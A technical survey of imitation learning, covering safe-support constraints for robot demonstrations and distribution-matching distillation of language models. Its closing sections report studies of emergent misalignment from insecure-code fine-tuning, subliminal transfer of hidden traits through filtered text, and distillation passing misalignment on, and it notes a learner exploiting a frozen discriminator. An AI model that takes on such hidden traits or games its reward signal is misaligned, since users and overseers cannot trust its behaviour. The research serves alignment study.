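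Suppose the safe delivery robot is on time in 10% of runs, late in 90% and never collides, while the skilled one, as before, is on time in 60%, late in 30% and collides in 10%. Ignoring dynamics, the solution drops the skilled robot's collisions and rescales the rest, which gives 67% on time and 33% late. If on-time, late and collision runs are worth 1, 0.5 and −5, the learner averages 0.83, more than either the safe demonstrator (0.55) or the skilled one (0.25).

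Dynamics can remove this gain. Suppose the robot can choose only between a fast route, where 10% of runs end in a collision by chance, and a slow route that is always late. The constraint rules out any use of the fast route because it could end in a collision, so the robot is late every time. To reach (0.67, 0.33, 0), the robot has to recognise in time which runs are heading for a collision.

### Support constraint or distribution matching

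If the learner matched the safe demonstrator, 90% of its deliveries would be late. A DemoDICE-style compromise minimises KL(ρ‖p_skill) + α KL(ρ‖p_safe). If p_safe gives collisions a probability of exactly zero, this objective also rules them out, and its optimum approaches DexDICE's as α shrinks. But estimated probabilities are rarely zero. The table shows what happens if the estimate for collisions is one in a million.

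| Objective | On time | Late | Collision | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the safe demonstrator | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Compromise, α = 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.0004 | 0.66 |
| Compromise, α = 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Support constraint | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.83 |

With a large α, the learner inherits the safe demonstrator's lateness, while a small α allows collisions again. The support constraint avoids this trade-off if the designer knows the boundary of the support.

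Seo and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid world small enough to solve exactly. An agent had to get past unsafe zones to reach a goal, and 1% of its moves failed. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 100 and a range of cut-offs for the support, and took the best result for each approach. The compromise lost return when the safe demonstrator performed poorly, while the support constraint kept returns high and costs low.

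Offline reinforcement learning made the same distinction earlier. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) constrains the learned policy to the support of the recorded one, so the learner can favour good actions that were rare in the data. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that existing constraints are too conservative, and restricts nothing inside the support. In imitation learning, *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* had already used a relaxed divergence to keep a learner near the support of its pool of demonstrations. DexDICE differs by taking the support from a separate set of safe demonstrations, which is its new contribution.

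### Two classifiers and a threshold

DexDICE uses a pool of unlabelled runs, with distribution q, that includes both sets of demonstrations. The pool shows how actions change the state. Training has four steps.

1. Train a classifier to separate the skilled runs from the pool, and use it to estimate the reward log(p_skill/q), as DemoDICE does.
2. Train another classifier to separate the safe runs from the pool, which gives an estimate of p_safe/q.
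3. Set a threshold so that slightly less than a share κ of the safe pairs score below it. Accept every state-action pair in the pool that reaches the threshold.
4. Compute DICE weights that favour accepted pairs, and clone the pool's actions with those weights.

The safe classifier can be trained without examples marked as unsafe. If the pool mixes safe and unsafe behaviour, ranking pairs by p_safe/q gives the same order as ranking them by how much more common they are in safe than in unsafe behaviour. The designer doesn't need to know the proportions of the mixture.

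Step 4 multiplies the weight of each accepted pair by exp(λ), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier that rises as long as rejected pairs have weight. No finite λ removes that weight entirely. In the robot example, λ = 5 cuts collisions from 10% to 0.07%.

The threshold makes the method depend on frequency, which it is meant to ignore. Suppose one safe run in a hundred ends in a collision by accident, so the safe distribution is (0.1, 0.89, 0.01). The strict support now contains all three outcomes, so the safe set no longer rules out collisions, and the best permitted distribution is the skilled one, with collisions in 10% of runs.

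A threshold can restore it. If half of the pool comes from each demonstrator, the ratios p_safe/q are 0.29 for on time, 1.50 for late and 0.18 for a collision. Any threshold κ between 1% and 11% rejects collisions and keeps the other outcomes. Above 11%, the threshold also rejects on-time runs, because the safe demonstrator was rarely on time, so the robot is always late. This range can't be found from the recordings, because they don't show which rare behaviours are mistakes. Seo and colleagues set κ to 1% for all their main simulated tests and to 20% for a physical robot.

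Estimating a support from few recordings is difficult. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) rewards a learner for staying within an estimate of the demonstrator's support. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that this works well with plenty of demonstrations but less well when they are sparse. DexDICE's classifier has an advantage because it can contrast safe recordings with the pool. On 8 of 11 tasks, it separated safe from unsafe data better than four methods that use only safe recordings. But its scores ranged from 0.95 down to 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

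### Results on 38 simulated tasks

Seo and colleagues relabelled a public collection of recordings from trained agents. A run counted as safe if its total cost stayed below a limit of 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task. It counted as skilled if its return exceeded that of 90% of the safe runs, whatever its cost. The learner received ten safe runs, ten skilled runs and the whole collection as its pool.

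The table gives average return and cost for three groups of tasks, two with simulated robots and one with driving. The cost limit is 1. The last two columns count the tasks on which each method stayed within the limit, and the tasks on which it also had the highest return, or tied for it, among methods within the limit.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium (return, cost) | Bullet Safety Gym (return, cost) | MetaDrive (return, cost) | Within limit | Best safe return |
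|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the skilled runs | 0.46, 1.99 | 0.57, 1.47 | 0.76, 1.68 | 5 | 1 |
| DemoDICE on the safe runs | 0.27, 0.68 | 0.46, 1.02 | 0.33, 0.28 | 32 | 9 |
| DemoDICE on the pool | 0.47, 1.84 | 0.63, 1.41 | 0.71, 1.79 | 12 | 5 |
| TraC | 0.19, 0.86 | 0.35, 0.53 | 0.23, 0.04 | 29 | 9 |
| DexDICE | 0.37, 0.71 | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.50, 0.69 | 31 | 19 |

TraC, a safe reinforcement learning method, was given rewards and costs estimated from the same demonstrations. DexDICE stayed within the limit on about as many tasks as TraC and the safer version of DemoDICE, but its returns were much higher.

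Both versions of DemoDICE minimise the compromise objective with α = 0.1. One reweights only the ten safe runs and is safe but slow to earn reward. The other reweights the whole pool and breaks the limit on 26 tasks. Which data a method may copy therefore matters at least as much as the form of its objective. Seo and colleagues used only one α on this benchmark, so a better value might narrow DexDICE's lead.

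DexDICE exceeded the limit on seven tasks. Choosing κ separately for each task brought five of them below the limit, but that choice used the true return and cost, which a designer with only demonstrations doesn't have. SafeDICE exceeded the limit on 20 tasks. Seo and colleagues attribute this to unsafe behaviour that its non-preferred runs didn't cover.

### Scarce and degraded demonstrations

Seo and colleagues ran further tests on six of the 38 tasks, using new recordings they generated with agents of known safety and skill. They varied the number of runs in each demonstration set from 2 to 20. DexDICE stayed safe and had the highest return of the safe methods, except when it had only two safe runs, which were too few to estimate the support.

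They then varied the quality of the sets. When only 5% of the safe runs were highly skilled, DexDICE still achieved high returns, while the baselines declined sharply. DexDICE exceeded the cost limit only when 5% or fewer of the skilled runs were also safe, because the two sets then had little behaviour in common.

In another test, they replaced some of the safe runs with unsafe ones, using a single task and 200 runs of each kind. DexDICE kept its return high and its cost low under moderate corruption. This is better than expected from the strict support constraint, since one bad run is enough to admit its unsafe steps. The classifier probably helps by giving those steps low scores. But DemoDICE on the safe runs also held up, so the test doesn't show an advantage for the support constraint.

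### Ten trials on a real robot

In a test with human demonstrations, one operator used a joystick to drive a four-wheeled robot past two obstacles to a goal. The operator recorded 10 aggressive runs, 10 conservative ones and 94 others. Each method then had ten trials. A violation is a time step in which the robot's laser scanner measured an obstacle closer than 65 centimetres, about 3 centimetres more than the robot's radius.

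| Method | Reached the goal | Average time | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the conservative runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
| Cloning runs that pass a safety filter | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.38% |
| DemoDICE on the pool | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
| FISOR-IL, with estimated costs | 8 of 10 | 16.9 s | 4.89% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |

DexDICE took less than half as long as the clone of the conservative runs and had no violations. But ten trials can't establish a low failure rate, because a robot that fails in one run out of five would still succeed ten times in a row about 11% of the time. DexDICE succeeded in two more trials than DemoDICE, whose two failures were both timeouts after cautious detours. The same person also drove both kinds of run in one arena, so the two sets probably had more in common than recordings from different people and places would.

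### The safety theorem

Seo and colleagues prove a guarantee about an ideal policy that never leaves the estimated safe support. Let N be the set of state-action pairs that occur in the pool but never in the safe distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over the recordings, the ideal policy never visits N if the following assumptions hold.

- Every pair in the safe support really is safe.
- The n safe pairs that set the threshold are independent draws from p_safe.
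- With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the trained classifier's score is within ε of the best possible score at every pair.
- The learner visits no pair more often than a fixed multiple of its frequency in the pool.
- The best possible score is at least μ on all safe pairs above some minimum density, and μ is greater than 2ε.
- κ > κ₀ + √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ), where κ₀ is the probability that a safe pair's best possible score is μ or lower.

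The optimal score is p_safe/(p_safe + q), which is zero on N, so the trained classifier scores every pair in N at ε or below. Under the last two assumptions, the threshold is at least μ − ε, which is above ε, so no pair in N passes.

These conditions are hard to meet. With κ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the last one requires more than 18,000 safe pairs even if κ₀ is zero. Ten runs of 1,000 steps would provide only 10,000, and successive steps of a run aren't independent. The error also seems unlikely to be small at every pair on the tasks where the classifier's score for separating safe from unsafe data was about 0.65, although harmless steps in unsafe runs may have lowered that score.

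The benchmark also doesn't meet the first assumption. Its safe runs only had to keep their total cost below a limit, so they can contain steps with nonzero cost. Those steps belong to the safe support, so staying inside it doesn't guarantee zero cost.

Finally, the trained network differs from the ideal policy because it draws its actions from a bell curve, which gives every action some probability. On six tasks, an average of 14.9% of its steps fell outside the estimated support, and on HalfCheetah 38% did. Seo and colleagues added a filter that adjusts each proposed action until the classifier accepts it or the search runs out of attempts. The filter cut the average to 0.9%. It also lowered cost from 0.45 to 0.36 and return from 0.65 to 0.62. The remaining cost probably comes mostly from steps that the estimated support wrongly includes.

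### Too little overlap

The problem has a useful solution only if some policy can stay inside both supports from start to finish. If the safe demonstrator always takes the west corridor and the skilled demonstrator always takes the east, every permitted policy has infinite reverse KL divergence from the skilled distribution. A few shared stretches aren't enough, because the robot also needs a permitted way to get from one to the next.

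Speed can also separate the supports. The physical robot's state included its velocity and its actions were velocity commands, so fast and slow steps at the same spot are different state-action pairs. DexDICE finished in less than half the time of the conservative clone. Either the operator sometimes drove fast in the conservative runs, or the classifier accepted speeds that those runs never contained. In the second case, the classifier's smoothness made the task solvable but also extended the support beyond what anyone had shown to be safe.

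A strict constraint has the opposite fault of excluding safe behaviour that nobody recorded, as with the harmless storeroom in an earlier section. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly criticises approximate support constraints for preventing a learner from generalising beyond its data. The exclusion can also be dangerous, because a robot pushed into a position that no safe run reached may have no permitted action, not even backing away.

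The support also depends on what the state includes. A careful operator might drive fast past a canteen, but only when it is empty. If the state doesn't include whether people are nearby, driving fast at that spot belongs to the safe support, and the learner may do it when people are there.

### Acts that are safe only when rare

A support constraint limits where the learner may go and what it may do there, but not how often. Suppose the robot works in a hospital, where the safe operators use the patients' lift in 2% of trips and the skilled operators use it in 70%. The safe operators' occasional trips delay nobody, but they put the lift in the safe support. DexDICE can then use the lift in 70% of trips and keep patients waiting. Matching the safe operators' distribution would have kept the share at 2%.

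The benchmark itself defines safety this way. If each costly step adds 1 to the total and the limit is 40, a run with 20 such steps is safe and a run with 60 is not, even if both repeat the same step.

A designer can also limit how often an agent visits a state or takes an action there. *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constrains how often an agent visits each state, although its agents sometimes break the limits early in training. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) derives a method for setting upper and lower bounds on individual state-action pairs. Capping the hospital robot's use of the lift at three times the safe operators' frequency would limit it to 6% of trips.

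Applying the same cap to every outcome would undo much of DexDICE's gain. The safe robot is on time in 10% of runs, so the learner could be on time in at most 30%, and its average value would fall from 0.83 to 0.65. Lift trips and punctual deliveries are both rare in the safe recordings, so someone has to specify that only the lift trips need a cap.

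## Language models trained to match a distribution of text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training it on recorded text is a form of imitation, which *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes as a decision process. The state is the text so far, including the prompt (the user's question or instruction). The action is the next token, which the environment just appends to the text.

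A robot can reach the same position by different routes, but a language model's state is all the text so far, so different choices of token always lead to different states. A learner that matches the distribution of complete texts therefore also matches the probability of each token given the text before it.

A model can match a distribution of text and still differ from the people who wrote it in ways the text doesn't record. Suppose customers ask where their parcel is. Staff look it up and reply, always correctly, "in the lobby" 60% of the time and "in the storeroom" 40% of the time. A model that can't look parcels up can match these percentages exactly, yet only 52% of its replies will be true (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The divergence doesn't depend on whether a reply is true, because the parcel's location isn't in the text. Nor does it depend on what the customer does after reading the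 reply.

### Maximum likelihood as forward KL

The standard training method is behavioural cloning. It maximises the log-probability of the recorded texts, and for a model that has already learned from a large general corpus it goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning. The log-probability of a text x is a sum over its tokens:

log π(x) = Σᵢ log π(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The forward KL between the recorded distribution p* and the model is

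KL(p*‖π) = Σₓ p*(x) log p*(x) − Σₓ p*(x) log π(x)

The first sum doesn't depend on the model, so raising the average log-probability of recorded texts lowers the forward KL on whole texts by the same amount.

For robots, the forward KL on state-action pairs adds a term for the mismatch between states to the cloning loss. Wulfmeier and colleagues write the same split for text and say that distribution matching adds the state term to maximum likelihood. (They call this divergence the reverse KL because they use the opposite naming convention.) But a state in text is a list of earlier tokens, so the state term is itself a sum of earlier next-token mismatches. Adding the two terms gives the ordinary next-token loss, with each token's loss multiplied by γ once for every token before it. Matching states under the forward KL therefore only gives early tokens more weight.

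A cloned model's errors still compound as it writes, a problem that language researchers call exposure bias. Several methods address it by training the model on its own output.

### MiniLLM and the reverse KL

In distillation, a small language model learns from a larger one. The literature calls them student and teacher; they are the learner and demonstrator here. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, minimise KL(π‖p*), the reverse KL from the learner's responses to the demonstrator's. The learner writes a response, and each token earns the reward

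log p*(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − log π(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This is the AIRL reward, but it needs no discriminator because the demonstrator's probabilities are available. Reinforcement learning then makes a token more likely if the total reward from that point to the end of the response is high.

A weak learner can lower this divergence in undesirable ways. Suppose the demonstrator gives an empty response 1% of the time. A learner that always gives one has a reverse KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats. If a learner instead writes 100 tokens with an average mismatch of 0.1 nats each, its reverse KL is 10 nats, so it counts as the worse imitator. Gu and colleagues did find that their learner drifted towards empty responses. They made three changes:

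- They divide the total of later rewards by the number of remaining tokens, so long responses no longer lose out.
- They sample each training token from a mixture of 20% demonstrator and 80% learner, because small learners had found repeated phrases that the demonstrator rates as probable.
- They compute the expected reward of the next token exactly, by summing over the vocabulary, which reduces noise.

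With the first change, the method no longer strictly minimises the reverse KL. Removing that change lowered a small learner's score for overlap with reference answers from 27.4 to 17.4 on the validation set, and removing the second instead lowered it to 22.3. The measured reverse KL still fell in those runs, while the learner produced short, repetitive or meaningless strings.

The training data were about 12,500 instructions with answers written by people. The table shows results for a learner with 7 billion parameters and a demonstrator with 13 billion, both from the LLaMA family. GPT-4 rated each response and a reference answer. The score is the responses' total rating as a percentage of the reference answers' total.

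| Training | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning people's answers | 73.0 | 69.2 | 61.6 |
| Matching next-token probabilities on people's answers | 73.7 | 70.5 | 62.7 |
| Cloning the demonstrator's answers | 73.6 | 71.5 | 62.6 |
| MiniLLM | 76.4 | 73.1 | 64.1 |
| Demonstrator | 79.0 | 75.5 | 65.1 |

MiniLLM closed about half of the gap between the best other method and the demonstrator. On two test sets, its answers overlapped more with the reference answers than the demonstrator's did. Gu and colleagues suspect this is because the demonstrator, itself trained by cloning, suffers from exposure bias. Sharpening is another likely cause, because all the models sampled their answers at random and a mode-seeking learner produces fewer of the demonstrator's unusual answers.

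Gu and colleagues report almost no loss of variety, based on how rarely four-word sequences repeat and how well the learner predicts test answers. They didn't measure how much its answers to a single prompt vary, and they argue that one correct answer is enough for many uses. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that recent methods increasingly favour the reverse KL because it gives better results. It adds that this objective concentrates learning on dominant modes and can stay low while the learner fits the rest of the distribution poorly.

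The demonstrator's probabilities can also mislead the learner in texts that the demonstrator would not have written. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, find that these probabilities sometimes discourage a correct line of reasoning or favour a wrong one. Their method drops a response if the demonstrator's probabilities disagree with a separate reward for the outcome. The reward adds information about correctness that matching the demonstrator does not provide. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that using prompts from the demonstrator's own later training improved the learner's performance but made its output notably less varied.

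### Inverse reinforcement learning for text

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether methods from robotics improve on maximum likelihood when the only data are recorded answers. Their main method is a version of IQLearn, which learns a reward and a policy together without a discriminator. It minimises, over the recorded tokens, the average of

λ ( v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ v(s′) )² − log π(a | s)

Setting λ to zero leaves only the last term, which is maximum likelihood. In the squared term, v(s) estimates the value of the text so far, and v(s′) estimates its value after the next token.

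A language model computes a score for every possible next token and turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so maximum likelihood doesn't determine the scores' overall level. IQLearn uses that level as v and ties it to the level one token later, so training on one token also depends on the tokens that follow.

The tests covered summaries, school mathematics and translation, with models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters. IQLearn gave small gains in task performance and larger gains in the variety of answers. It also overfit less on small data sets, where maximum likelihood got worse as training went on. For the smallest model, an IQLearn update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for maximum likelihood.

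GAIL was harder to use. An update took 451 milliseconds, and the learner also had to generate text, which took about as long. Wulfmeier and colleagues had to start it from a model already trained by maximum likelihood and add a maximum-likelihood term to its loss. Even then, it was very hard to stabilise on one of the two model families.

Letting IQLearn also train on the learner's own text increased variety but hardly improved performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to the form of the state, which for a language model is the text so far. A robot that drifts towards a wall can steer back to a position the demonstrators visited, but a model that can't delete a wrong word can never return to a recorded text, so it learns less from practising on its own mistakes.

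That practice made the learned reward more informative. For summaries, the rank correlation between the reward and overlap with reference summaries was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for a reward from maximum likelihood. For mathematics, the correlation with correct answers was only 0.17. The reward can capture what recorded solutions look like, but correctness depends on the final number.

### Adversarial distillation

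MiniLLM needs the demonstrator's token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often withhold. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) introduces generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which needs only the demonstrator's answers. GAD trains a discriminator D on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the demonstrator and one from the learner. The loss is the Bradley-Terry formula from T-REX, with the demonstrator's answer ranked higher.

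The learner then uses reinforcement learning to maximise D on its own answers. With the best possible discriminator, D equals log p* − log π plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. GAD therefore has the same reward as AIRL and MiniLLM, and in theory minimises the same reverse KL. In a toy test by Ye and colleagues, GAD concentrated on part of a distribution with several peaks, while cloning spread over all of them.

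The demonstrator was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from real conversations. Both networks first trained for one round on its answers, because the discriminator could otherwise tell the two sources apart too easily. GPT-4o wrote reference answers to the test prompts and scored the models against them.

| Learner | Test set | Before | Cloning | GAD | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
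| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Conversations | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Conversations | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Dolly | 45.1 | 44.8 | 46.7 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Dolly | 49.1 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 49.8 |

GAD beat cloning for all five learners on all four test sets, and human judges also preferred it. The larger learner scored slightly above its demonstrator, GPT-5-Chat. This is weak evidence that the learner became as capable as GPT-5-Chat, because the score hardly separates the two models. On a third test set, the learner scored 50.0 before distillation and the demonstrator scored 49.9. Ye and colleagues also picked the version of each learner that GPT-4o scored highest.

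Cloned learners shared more short word sequences with the demonstrator than GAD's did, yet scored lower, so copying its phrasing closely wasn't enough.

The discriminator has to keep training. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the learner began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the demonstrator's. A frozen discriminator has only learned to compare the demonstrator with an earlier version of the learner, so its scores are unreliable for new kinds of answer. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines which of the learner's answers the discriminator should see, and adds persistent comparisons to steady the reward while the learner still trains on fresh answers. According to *SODA* (2026), cloning is still the usual baseline when only text is available because it is simple and stable.

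### Narrow bad examples and broad effects

All these methods match answers to a particular set of prompts. The divergence is measured only on those prompts, but training can also change answers to other prompts because the same network produces them.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples that answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026) of the journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers recommended violence or said that AI should enslave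 humanity.

There were three control groups. One learned from secure code, and another from a data set designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The third learned from insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a lesson on security. None of the three showed the broad effect. Betley and colleagues repeated the main training ten times and each control six times, so a single unlucky run can't explain the difference.

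The third control suggests that the insecure code alone doesn't cause the effect, since matching the same kind of code has different consequences depending on the request before it. One plausible reading is that giving bad code to an unsuspecting user fits a generally malicious writer, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not. The divergence on coding prompts doesn't determine which kind of writer the model should resemble on other prompts.

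Misalignment spreads unevenly across questions, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. The effect also occurs in reward models, which score text. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), training on 1,000 pairs that ranked a harmful answer higher raised one reward model's preference for harm from 0% to between 86% and 97% in seven other subject areas. A benign control didn't have this effect.

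### Traits carried by unrelated text

A demonstrator can pass on a flaw even if none of its recorded text shows it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any references to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. Particle.news reports in *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* that the learner named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without this training. A learner trained on numbers from a misaligned demonstrator gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

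Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when demonstrator and learner started from the same model. Their explanation is that the trait slightly changes the demonstrator's probabilities for numbers. A learner with the same starting weights can best reproduce those changes by moving its weights in a similar direction, which also gives it the trait. Training the learner to match the demonstrator's numbers therefore changes what it says about animals, even though it was not trained to match what the demonstrator says about them.

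Researchers still disagree about how subliminal learning works. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the learner acquires a fixed shift in its internal activity that corresponds to the transferred trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the network instead of updating all its weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed transfer in a small model after updating all its weights.

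Tang and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights. When demonstrator and learner were the same model, 97% of learners favoured the animal more than every control did, typically exceeding their matched controls by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the original training data both differed, 19% of learners did, typically by less than one point.

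Removing suspicious content is therefore an unreliable defence. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that traits have passed to the learner even when the text was faithfully paraphrased, and even when its meaning contradicted those traits.

### Direct tests on the learner's own output

Betley et al. and Cloud et al. used supervised fine-tuning, so their results apply to cloning. They apply only by analogy to methods such as MiniLLM, in which the learner generates its own training text. Two papers from 2026 tested such methods directly.

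Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made a demonstrator misaligned by training it on narrow bad data, such as harmful medical advice. They then trained copies of the original model on harmless prompts, using three methods with the same number of steps. They first removed misaligned answers from the demonstrator's text, which two of the methods use. The table shows how often each model gave coherent but misaligned answers in medical and sports tests.

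| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Demonstrator | 83.3% |
| Cloning the demonstrator's text | 57.6% |
| Forward KL to its token probabilities, on its text | 71.5% |
| Reverse KL, on the learner's own text | 67.2% |

The reverse KL passed on more misalignment than cloning did, although the learner was never trained on the demonstrator's text. One possible explanation is that the learner occasionally wrote a misaligned answer and the demonstrator scored it highly, which reinforced it. Askin and colleagues tested this by filtering out such answers before each update. The filter removed 15% to 20% of the learner's answers, but the final misalignment rates were about the same.

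A mode-seeking divergence gave little protection here, as expected when the flaw is the demonstrator's most common behaviour. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a flaw that appears in 2% of the demonstrator's answers.

The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment the learner picked up. With mathematics problems, all three methods produced misalignment rates of roughly 25% to 32%, even with six times as many prompts. The demonstrator determined where the misalignment appeared. In another model, a demonstrator trained on bad medical tutoring produced nearly the same pattern in the learner whether it supervised its own answers or those of a model trained on bad sports summaries. Supervision by an aligned demonstrator also brought misaligned learners back to about their original level.

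Tang and colleagues tested whether a learner trained with the reverse KL takes on its demonstrator's preferences. The demonstrator learned from invented documents that people love a certain animal most. The learner continued ordinary passages, which the researchers screened for animal words, and trained on the demonstrator's probabilities for every possible next token. It took on the preference more than control learners did, whose demonstrator had read invented documents without animals. A few hundred distinct passages produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

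This transfer is easier to explain than the one through numbers. Even where the learner writes "the", the demonstrator gives "bear" a slightly raised probability, which the divergence takes into account. In a related test with a forward KL on the ten most likely tokens, leaving out the names of ten animals sharply reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it, and related words may have carried the rest.

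A demonstrator's own answers don't fully predict what it will pass on to a learner. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements about the animal from the end of each invented document to the start, the demonstrator stayed about as biased, but the learner picked up much less of the preference.
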